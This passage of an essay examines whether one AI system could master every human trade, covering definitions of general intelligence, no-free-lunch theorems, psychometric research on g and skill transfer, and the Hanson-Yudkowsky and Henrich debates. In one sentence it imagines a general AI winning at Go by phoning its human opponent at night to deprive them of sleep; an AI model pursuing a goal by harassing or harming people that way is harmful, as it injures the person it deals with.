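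Over three years, Ford hired about 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees and others from suppliers. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that they train younger staff, hold weekly reviews to find likely faults before a design reaches the factory, and reprogram AI tools that weren't working well. In a leading survey of new-car quality, Ford rose from tenth place in 2025 to first among mainstream brands in 2026.

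We can't tell from the ranking how much of this was due to the veterans. Ford was also using an AI vision system in 33 factories, with more than 1,000 cameras checking details such as hose and electrical connections, and its recalls were still expensive. But the company would hardly have hired so many experienced people if their knowledge had already been available from its tools and younger staff. The case doesn't rule out the tools acquiring this knowledge, since part of the veterans' job is to improve them.

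### Planning from one place and learning in many

Scott's planners sent instructions from an office. An AI could do the same, taking in regional statistics and issuing orders, and most of Hayek's argument would apply to it. It couldn't recover details that the statistics left out, however clever its calculations.

But an AI system doesn't have to work from one place. Suppose copies of one model pilot ships in a thousand harbours. Each copy takes in the local depth readings and the tugs' radio messages, keeps a record of how ships have handled there, and makes its own decisions. This is much more like having a "man on the spot" in every harbour than like having a central board. If the copies don't share their records, they are like a thousand local pilots with the same basic training, none of whom knows every harbour. If any copy can consult all the records, the system as a whole has far more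 local knowledge than any human pilot could. Because sandbanks move, it would still need fresh readings from each harbour.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, objects to picturing advanced AI as a machine separate from people. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that corporations and democracies are already superintelligent, because they can do things that no individual can. He thinks digital systems cut off from people are dangerous because they lack feedback, and of little use because they play no part in production. One of his examples is *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement, which gave factory workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process so that they could improve their own step. Weyl's objection applies well to a planner that relies only on its own databases, but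 less well to the harbour pilots, which would get feedback every time a ship docked.

They could still cause the problem that worried Scott. If ports stopped employing human pilots, after a generation there might be nobody who could tell when the system was handling a harbour badly. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) discusses the related concern that people who delegate tasks to AI may not gain the expertise they otherwise would. Copies with the same training could also make the same mistake in every harbour at once, much as a pest could spread through a forest planted only with spruce.

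AI doesn't inevitably erode local knowledge, because using it can also create such knowledge. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces the productivity gains from firms' investments in AI to firm-specific knowledge that people acquire by doing the work. A port could also preserve local knowledge by having human pilots bring in some ships each week, as airline crews practise flying without the autopilot.

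## What it would mean for an intelligence to be general

An AI that could pilot ships in a thousand harbours would still have mastered only one trade. People who expect a single system to learn every trade usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they disagree about what "general" means. A system could meet some of the best-known definitions without being able to bake bread.

### Doing well in every environment

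Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offered the broadest definition. They compared psychologists' definitions and concluded that most share one idea, that intelligent agents can achieve their goals in many different environments. They then turned this idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

- π is the agent. It takes in everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
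- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
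- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe gets about a millionth of the weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. On an intelligence test, 10 is the right answer, so people score higher by using Occam's razor.

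Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does well only at chess. A crude program that kept a table of which actions had worked would score higher, since it could exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

A real bakery, with its flour, ovens, customers and staff, would take an enormous number of bits to describe, so its weight in the measure is practically zero. The combined weight of all the trades that people practise is also practically zero, so a machine could fail at every one of them and barely lower its score. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

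They describe a perfect agent, called AIXI. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes whichever action it expects to bring the most total reward. No program can calculate *K* for every environment, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on estimating the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

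Complexity also depends on the programming language used to measure it. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for reasonable languages, but Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an awkward choice of language can make AIXI score badly and a simple program score well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. Relying on the razor when evidence is missing certainly carries some danger. If patients who took a drug recovered more often, the simplest explanation is that the drug worked, but perhaps only the healthier patients were well enough to take it.

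### Learning from little experience

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by performance. A developer can buy performance at almost any task by giving a system enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. Chollet (2019) therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This efficiency depends on three further things: the system's priors (what it knew before it started), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from anything it has practised, which he calls generalization difficulty. Leaving out some details, his formula is roughly

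intelligence ≈ average over the tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two machines start with the same knowledge and end up baking equally well, but one needed 50 practice loaves and the other 50,000. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent, at least at baking, even though their bread tastes the same.

Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires only knowledge that people seem to be born with or acquire very early, such as that objects persist. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the test, defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

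*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on these puzzles differed in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand, so accuracy alone doesn't show how efficient a system is. But the puzzles may measure a talent for one kind of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. Someone who solves coloured-grid puzzles quickly may still take a long time to learn how dough should feel.

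Efficient learning matters more for some trades than for others. A machine that needs a million examples can still learn to answer support calls, because companies have records of millions of calls. It couldn't learn to negotiate treaties that way, because there have been too few treaties. So an inefficient learner might master every trade with plentiful data and fail to learn the rest.

### Matching people

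Most definitions of AGI use people as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. It also sorts them by whether the system must handle every possible task, every task people can do, or only the important ones.

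Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AGI should match or exceed a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency in cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

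| Definition | Would the system have to bake as well as the Osaka baker? |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No, because one bakery has almost no weight |
| Chollet | No, but it should learn baking from little practice, if baking is among the tasks |
| Hassabis | It might need the baker's judgement, but probably not the kneading |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, because most well-educated adults can't |
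| OpenAI | Probably, though "most" leaves room for exceptions |

Hassabis's definition comes close to requiring mastery of every trade if "humans" includes the best expert in each field, but only for the parts of the work that count as cognitive. The other definitions require much less. The claim that one system could have every skill at expert level is therefore stronger than most claims about AGI, and a company could correctly announce AGI by its own definition even if its system could not do many trades.

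### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved several "no free lunch" theorems, one of which seems to show that no learner can be general. It concerns learners that see some labelled cases and predict the labels of new ones. If every possible way of labelling the cases is equally likely, all learners have the same average error on cases they haven't seen, which is 50% when there are two possible labels.

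For example, a baker has three unfamiliar flours, A, B and C. Each makes either good bread (1) or bad bread (0), so there are eight possibilities, from 000 to 111. She tries A and B and has to predict C. One learner predicts that C will be the same as B, and a perverse one predicts the opposite.

| Results for A and B | Remaining possibilities | "Same as B" is right if the truth is | "Opposite of B" is right if the truth is |
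|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases. A cleverer rule wouldn't do better, because the two possibilities in each row look identical to a learner that has seen only A and B. It must make the same prediction for both, and that prediction will be wrong for one of them. More data wouldn't help either, because even after a thousand flours, the possibilities would still come in pairs that differed only in the next flour.

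Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that the theorems depend entirely on the assumption of equal likelihood. This amounts to assuming that past observations have no bearing on what comes next. Learning would be impossible in such a world, so all learners would do equally badly. A baker who had made good bread from a thousand bags of flour would still have only an even chance with the next bag.

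Suppose instead that flours sold in the same town tend to be alike, so that 000 and 111 each have a probability of 35% and the other six possibilities have 5% each. "Same as B" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, so it succeeds 35 + 5 + 5 + 35 = 80% of the time, while the perverse learner succeeds 20% of the time. This single regularity is enough to make one learner much better than the other.

Our world contains plenty of regularities, and different fields seem to share some kinds of them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) tests how far the labels in real datasets can be compressed. If labels are random, the chance of shortening them by even 11 bits is at most about one in a thousand, however many there are. The labels in most of the real datasets compressed by far more than that, so they must have followed patterns.

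Goldblum and colleagues also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged the numbers into squares, and fed them to networks designed to recognise photographs. The tables had nothing in common with photographs, yet the networks fitted the correct labels more easily than random ones, and the researchers proved that much of what the networks learned would carry over to new cases. Even untrained language models tended to favour simple sequences over complicated ones. This preference for simple patterns seems to be useful in many fields, which would explain why the same kinds of network now do jobs that each used to need a separate design.

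That is good evidence that one learning method can work in many fields, but weaker evidence about trades in general, because all the datasets came from fields where someone had already recorded the important facts as numbers.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he never claimed all possibilities are equally likely in the real world, but that rejecting that assumption isn't enough to determine which learner to use. If flours in the same town tended to differ, the perverse learner would do better. Someone who trusts a learner must therefore assume that its biases suit the world, and the data can't justify that assumption without circular reasoning. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues for assuming only that the world has some structure and that simpler structures are more likely.

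Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker version of the theorem that doesn't assume that all situations are equally likely. Any rule that goes from data straight to predictions will do badly in some situation where another such rule would do well. So no learner could master every task that some learner could master. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the original theorem because it gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

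The weaker version has little force for practical skills. People learned baking, nursing and bricklaying with much the same kind of brain, whereas a mathematician can pick arbitrary tasks to defeat a particular learner. Every trade must therefore contain regularities that at least one kind of learner can find. The theorem gives no reason to think a machine couldn't share the preferences that made this learning possible, though it doesn't guarantee that any given machine will.

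### LeCun, Hassabis and whether people are general

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that the whole idea of general intelligence is confused. He argued about it with Hassabis on social media in December 2025, and then set out the case at length with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People consider themselves general because they judge generality by the tasks that people can do.
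2. In fact, evolution specialised them for surviving in the physical world, and they are poor at many tasks outside that range.
3. Any system has limited energy, memory and time. What it spends on one task it can't spend on another, and learning one task can interfere with another.
4. So a specialist will usually beat a generalist at the specialist's own task.
5. People are nevertheless extremely useful, because they can quickly learn the things that matter to them.
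6. So AI researchers should give up on generality and aim for systems that adapt quickly to important tasks, including tasks that people can't do.

Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example for premise 2. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but a cheap computer program can beat him easily. They conclude that people in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is merely much better than the rest.

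Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in whatever it is learning. But he said brains are "in fact extremely general", because with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything a computer can compute. He also found it remarkable that people could invent chess, and play it as well as Carlsen does, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

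Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people aren't general in either sense. People have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, even if a brain could compute anything with unlimited amounts of both. People think they are general because they can't see the problems they can't handle.

Three flours can be sorted into two groups in eight ways. If a task involves sorting objects by 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million kinds of object, and the number of ways to sort them into two groups has more than 300,000 digits. No brain or computer could store more than a tiny fraction of those. But nearly all of them have no pattern and nobody would want to learn them, so being unable to memorise a million random answers doesn't make someone a worse nurse or baker.

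Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time has a weakness too. In the discussion that followed Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out that a universal computer can imitate any other computer but usually runs much more slowly. Being slow can ruin a practical skill such as cycling, so being able to compute anything eventually doesn't establish that a system can learn any trade.

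Both sides are therefore right about something, but neither point settles whether one system could learn every trade. Premises 3 and 4 matter more. Goldfeder and colleagues say that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share shrinks to nothing. That is true, but there are only finitely many trades. Suppose there are 10,000, and each takes one unit of computing power to learn to an expert's standard. A system with 10,000 units could learn them all, even if nothing it learned in one trade helped with another. A specialist that spent all 10,000 units on baking would probably bake better, but the first system would still have mastered every trade, including baking, to an expert's standard.

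Interference between tasks is a more serious problem, because adding resources may not solve it. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at folding proteins, but they concede that it might if it "internally recovers specialization", meaning that it contains separate parts for separate tasks and sends each job to the right part. Some large models already do something similar, using only some of their parameters for any given input. If this works well enough, a single system could have many skills by containing many specialists. Somebody might object that this is really many systems, but the distinction would probably not matter to a person who used it for both baking and bricklaying. How far today's general models lag behind specialists has to be settled by measurement.

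Their own goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as the ability to adapt so as to outperform people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. This is very close to saying that one system could *learn* every trade, though they deny that it would have to master all of them at once. They measure such a system by how fast it learns, much as Chollet does, but they object to his use of the word "general" and to using human intelligence as the benchmark. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

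### Strange intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues still want to rank AI systems on a single scale, the speed of learning. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that any single scale makes sense. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a vast number of both, and no correct way to weigh one goal or environment against another.

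Suppose one system scores 9 out of 10 for mathematics and 2 for kneading, and another scores 5 for each. If both skills count equally, the first system has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. If kneading counts twice as much, the second does, 5 against about 4.3. Either choice of weights is arbitrary, and a real comparison would involve thousands of skills. People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, a pattern that psychologists summarise as the *g* factor. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to expect the same pattern in a machine, so we can infer little about what else a machine can do from a high score on an IQ test.

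Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence may be far better than any person at one task and fail at another that a child could do. Their example is image recognition programs that mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone alters the picture too slightly for people to notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to the ones people make when they see optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

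If they are right, a machine's success in most trades doesn't show that it will succeed in the next one. Monumental's trouble with black bricks suggests that even success at some jobs within a trade can be a poor guide to the rest. An employer would have to test the machine in each trade, probably under many different conditions.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't rule out a machine that masters everything. A system that did at least as well as the best expert in every trade would match or beat any person under any weighting of the skills, so comparing them wouldn't require a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is unlikely, because they expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI systems work differently from human minds. They may be right, but this prediction doesn't follow just from intelligence having many dimensions. A machine that works differently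 from human minds might have weaknesses only outside the trades people practise.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the concept for a different reason. In a 2024 essay, she argued that definitions like OpenAI's reduce human intelligence to whatever the market will pay for. Under such definitions, a machine's makers can call it intelligent, or even superhuman, just because it produces valuable work faster than people do. She thinks this leaves out most of the human mind, including feeling and understanding one's place in the world, and encourages people to think less of themselves.

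Vallor is right that producing paid work is a poor definition of human intelligence. The nurse's employer pays her to look after Mr Ellis, but much of what they value about their relationship would never appear in an estimate of her output. Vallor's objection, however, is about what people should call such a machine, not how much of the paid work it could do.

### Whether AI already has general intelligence

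Some people think AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023) that language models had achieved generality, though with many flaws. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was very slow by later standards but could run many different kinds of program.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case in *Nature* in February 2026. They require a general intelligence to have breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those areas. Johnson writes in the University of California's account of their article that they don't require it to be perfect, master every task, work like a human brain or surpass human beings.

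They then set out three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. They concluded that the best language models had reached the first two levels, which is more than anyone requires of a person before considering them generally intelligent. A few months later, Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which suggests that models have begun to produce work at the third level too.

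Some philosophers think the argument moves too quickly. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the article, criticises it for sliding from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Daniel Story raised a similar problem about bodies in the discussion at Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. To critics who object that models have no bodies, Chen and colleagues reply that requiring movement is an anthropocentric bias, and they mention Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis didn't make him less intelligent. But their definition already uses humans as the standard, and Story counts controlling one's movements among people's core cognitive abilities.

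The Hawking example is a convincing argument about intelligence but would be a bad one about practical skill. Hawking couldn't knead dough, however intelligent he was, and neither can a model without a body.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raised an older objection. An enormous table that listed a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. So behaviour alone can't prove intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its answers. Legg and Hutter had already considered this objection to their definition and said they didn't care how a machine worked, as long as it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments. For mastery of a trade, their attitude seems reasonable. A hospital would want to know whether a system could deal with patients and situations nobody had prepared it for, but wouldn't also need to settle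 whether it was intelligent.

Critics also complain that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. This contradicts Chollet's view of intelligence. Chen and colleagues are right about skill, because two players of the same strength will win equally often. But someone who wanted to know which player would learn another game faster might reasonably bet on the one who took a year.

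Chen and colleagues argue that models have general intelligence in the sense that individual people have it. Nobody has ever been an expert baker, surgeon, harbour pilot and diplomat at once, so even if Chen and colleagues are right, it doesn't follow that an AI has mastered every trade or ever will.

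## Why humans can master many trades

Most people could have learned any of many trades. A child who became a baker in Osaka might have become a bricklayer or a harbour pilot somewhere else. No other animal is nearly as versatile. Researchers disagree about why, and their explanations lead to different guesses about what a machine would need.

### What mental tests predict

One approach is to look at how people differ. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. The correlation between French and English marks was 0.67, so differences in one accounted for about 45% (0.67²) of the differences in the other. Spearman proposed that each mark reflects a general factor, *g*, plus something specific to the subject. If so, the correlation between two subjects is the product of their correlations with *g*:

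*r*(French, English) = *r*(French, *g*) × *r*(English, *g*)

*General intelligence*, an online article, gives 0.88 for French, so the figure for English would have to be about 0.76. In modern sets of mental tests, *g* typically accounts for about half of the variation in scores.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise from many small, unrelated abilities as well as from a single general one. Suppose the mind has 100 of these small abilities, all equally important, and each test draws on 60 at random. Any two tests will share about 36, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. A statistician would find a strong *g* factor, even though this mind has no general ability.

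Whatever *g* is, it has some bearing on how well people do their jobs. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter pooled earlier research and estimated that tests of general mental ability correlate 0.51 with job performance. Much of that figure came from a statistical correction. If an employer hires only high scorers, scores vary less among employees than among applicants, and the test looks less useful than it was for choosing between applicants. Researchers correct for this with a standard formula, where *r* is the correlation among employees and *u* is how many times more spread out the applicants' scores are:

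corrected *r* = *ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

If *r* is 0.25 and *u* is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.36. But if the employees' scores were really as varied as the applicants', it should have stayed at 0.25.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that their field had made this mistake for decades. They explain in a follow-up article that about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and whose employers had almost never used that test to hire them. Their scores should have been nearly as varied as those of applicants, yet researchers had applied a large correction worked out from other studies. Without that correction, the estimate fell to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, which pools 153 samples from this century, puts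 it at 0.22.

Some psychologists reject the lower figures. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that these figures lead to several paradoxes. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* objects that Sackett and colleagues didn't allow for job complexity, which matters because Schmidt and Hunter had found that the tests predict performance much better in complex jobs than in simple ones. The debate continued in 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues defended the use of the tests in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

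Even a correlation of 0.51 would leave about three-quarters of differences in performance unexplained, and 0.22 would leave about 95%. Sackett and colleagues also found that the best predictors, on average, were specific to the job, such as structured interviews and tests of job knowledge. But a job knowledge test measures what someone has already learned, so it is little use for choosing between beginners. General ability could still be important for learning a trade. Schmidt and Hunter thought *g* predicts performance mainly because people with more of it pick up job knowledge faster.

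### Sternberg's tests of tacit knowledge

The psychologist Robert Sternberg thought that tests of *g* leave out a separate "practical intelligence", and that he could measure it by testing tacit knowledge. In one test he wrote with Richard Wagner, people imagine being a second-year assistant professor who has published two unrelated papers but has no research area of their own. They rate how good various next steps would be, and score well if their ratings resemble those of successful professors.

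Wagner and Sternberg gave a business version of their tacit-knowledge test to 45 managers on a leadership course. Scores had almost no correlation with IQ, but correlated 0.61 with performance on simulated business problems, compared with 0.38 for IQ. In Kenya, Sternberg and colleagues found that village children who scored higher on a test of knowledge about herbal medicines tended to do worse on vocabulary tests.

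Linda Gottfredson, a sociologist who studies intelligence, attacked this research in 2003. She pointed out that Sternberg based a very large claim, that practical intelligence is distinct from *g* and predicts success at least as well, on a few poorly documented studies in five occupations. She also accused him and his colleagues of reporting their results selectively. The range of scores is a problem here too, because people on a course for managers are mostly fairly bright, so their IQs don't vary much and can't correlate strongly with anything.

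The Kenyan result is weak evidence for a second kind of intelligence. Families who expect a child to stay in the village may teach more about herbs and care less about school, so the children may simply have learned different things. Sternberg also needed to show that practical intelligence is general. His best evidence was a correlation of 0.58 between undergraduates' scores on the tests for professors and for managers. But the undergraduates had done neither job, so they were probably using common sense rather than tacit knowledge.

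Michael McDaniel and colleagues found in 2007 that scores on similar tests, which ask people to judge what to do at work, have a correlation of about 0.3 with general mental ability, so the two overlap only partly. This supports Sternberg's claim that IQ tests leave out something useful, but not his claim that it amounts to another general ability. His tests also use written questions and answers, so they cover only part of what the earlier dispute was about and wouldn't measure skills such as a baker's feel for dough.

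### How little training carries over

If different trades used the same general skill, practising one should make people better at the others. Schools once taught Latin partly because teachers believed it trained the mind for everything else. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested whether training carries over in this way. They had people practise estimating the areas of paper rectangles until they were much better at it, then asked them to estimate larger rectangles and other shapes. Their estimates of these improved far less, and unevenly. Thorndike concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share identical elements.

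A student known as S.F. is a more dramatic example. K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 that, over more than 200 hours of practice, he went from remembering strings of about 7 digits to strings of about 80. He was a keen runner and had learned to treat groups of digits as running times, such as 3492 as a good time for a mile. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember about six.

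Far transfer is transfer between very different tasks, such as chess and mathematics, or memory exercises and reasoning. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 87 publications on training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People got better at tasks like the ones they had practised, but there was no convincing evidence that their reasoning or reading improved. In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about cognitive training more broadly. The average far transfer was about zero when the control group also did something engaging and the researchers allowed for unpublished studies that had found no benefit.

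Schooling may be an exception. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of school raises IQ by one to five points. But a year of school involves many different tasks, so pupils may be learning many skills that overlap with the tests rather than improving their general intelligence.

Knowing the theory behind a skill can also help people adapt it. In 1908 Charles Judd had boys throw darts at a target under water, where the bending of light makes it appear in the wrong place. He had explained refraction to only half of them. With the target 12 inches down, both groups did about equally well, because even the boys who knew the theory had to practise. When he raised it to 4 inches, those boys adjusted much faster because they understood what had changed.

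People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, yet practice at one rarely helps with the rest. This could be because people differ in how fast they learn, while practice mostly adds knowledge of the particular task. A quick apprentice might learn baking in a year and then bricklaying in a year, while a slow one takes three years over each, and knowing how to bake wouldn't help either of them lay bricks. So people are versatile mostly because they can learn a new trade from scratch, not because they carry skill over from the old one.

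### A general ability to think

Tests that measure differences between people can't explain why nearly everyone can learn trades that no chimpanzee can. *General intelligence* compares using *g* to explain this to studying flight by measuring which pigeons fly best. Someone who wanted to build the first aeroplane would do better to ask how birds fly at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers that humans have a general ability to think. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, he writes that "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire". *General intelligence* sets out a fuller argument for this view:

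1. People learn a huge variety of trades much better than chimpanzees do.
2. Evolution can't have given them a separate instinct for each, because most trades are far too recent.
3. So different trades must involve some of the same mental work.
4. Human brains must be better at that work.
5. People underestimate how much trades have in common, because they can see the differences between a ship and an anvil but can't see what the brain is doing.

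Captains and smiths both have to break a long plan into familiar steps and correct their movements as they go, though an ancient Greek might have thought they needed entirely different minds. *General intelligence* predicts that the more we learn about the brain, the more of this shared work we will find.

Having one mind for everything is also useful because practical problems cross fields. A program that knows only Go can win only by placing stones, while a general intelligence might realise that its human opponent needs sleep and phone them during the night to tire them. Similarly, a baker has to deal with dough, staff and the landlord, and a decision about one often affects the others.

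Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, and premise 3 seems to follow from them. But the argument doesn't establish what the common work is. It could be planning and reasoning, as Yudkowsky's examples suggest, or learning from other people. The argument also doesn't show how much any two skills differ. *General intelligence* admits that programs became superhuman at Go without being general, so a machine can sometimes use a specialised method to do something that people do with a general ability.

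### A great many particular tools

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks no single trick explains why humans can master many trades. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges. They mainly debated whether an AI could suddenly improve itself and take over the world, but the answer depended partly on what intelligence consists of.

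In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that most of the value of human tools and knowledge comes from a very large number of specific tools and pieces of knowledge, and relatively little from the most general ones. He thinks the same is true of minds. He suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann may have been slightly better than the rest of us at 100,000 small things, though his admirers assume he was better at about five fundamental ones.

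Hanson's favourite comparison is with cities. New York works well because millions of details are right, and nobody has a theory for designing a better city from scratch. He also notes that a program with 100,000 lines of code may spend 90% of its time running 100 of them. The equivalent of those 100 lines might take up most of the space in a brain, so a scientist who understood them might think she understood the brain while knowing hardly anything about what it could do.

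*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson applying this to the *g* factor. Hanson suggests that many distinct parts of the brain contribute to each task, which would make people's scores on different tasks rise and fall together. This is close to Thomson's point, and it means that *g* is no evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply over Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down common sense. Hanson admired it. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc knew almost nothing. If someone replaced all its English words with random labels, it might still be able to count and check some logic, but nothing would connect the label for "Paris" to a city. Deep Blue, by contrast, would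 play chess just as well if its words were replaced. Hanson answered that replacing every word a person hears with a random label would ruin their conversation too.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were both partly right. Cyc's failure counts against Hanson. Language models became broad by taking in an enormous amount of content, as Hanson might have expected, but they learned it by a general method, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. Hanson was much further off about timing. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and progress since then has made that look very unlikely. He based his estimate on the belief that progress comes in many small steps, but those steps can come quickly.

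### Stranded explorers

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their versatility mainly to culture. On his account, individuals are very good at copying others but not especially good at working things out, and over many generations copying has built up skills that nobody could have invented alone.

Henrich tests this with explorers, who had modern human brains but not the local culture. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships into the Canadian Arctic, where ice trapped them near King William Island. All 129 men died, although Inuit had lived in the area for centuries. Henrich describes what the men would have had to know just to catch a seal in winter. A hunter finds a breathing hole in the ice and smells it to tell whether a seal still uses it. He feels the shape of the hole with a curved piece of antler, then covers it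 with snow and leaves a wisp of down in a small gap. When the down moves, he drives in a harpoon he has made from bone and driftwood. He also needs clothes that let him stand still in the cold for hours, and a way to melt snow for drinking water. Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Inuit and survived.

The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills had similar trouble in Australia in 1861. When they ran short of food at Cooper Creek, the Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers then found and prepared nardoo themselves, but they grew weaker despite eating plenty of it, probably because it contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha's way of preparing it reduced this danger. Burke and Wills died, while their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

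These stories show that intelligence is a poor substitute for local knowledge when people have only weeks to learn. But intelligence may still have been important in creating that knowledge, since somebody had to think of trying a wisp of down. Franklin's men were also a bad test of what a clever person could learn, because they were ill and the island might not have fed another 129 people however well they hunted.

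### Poisonous roots

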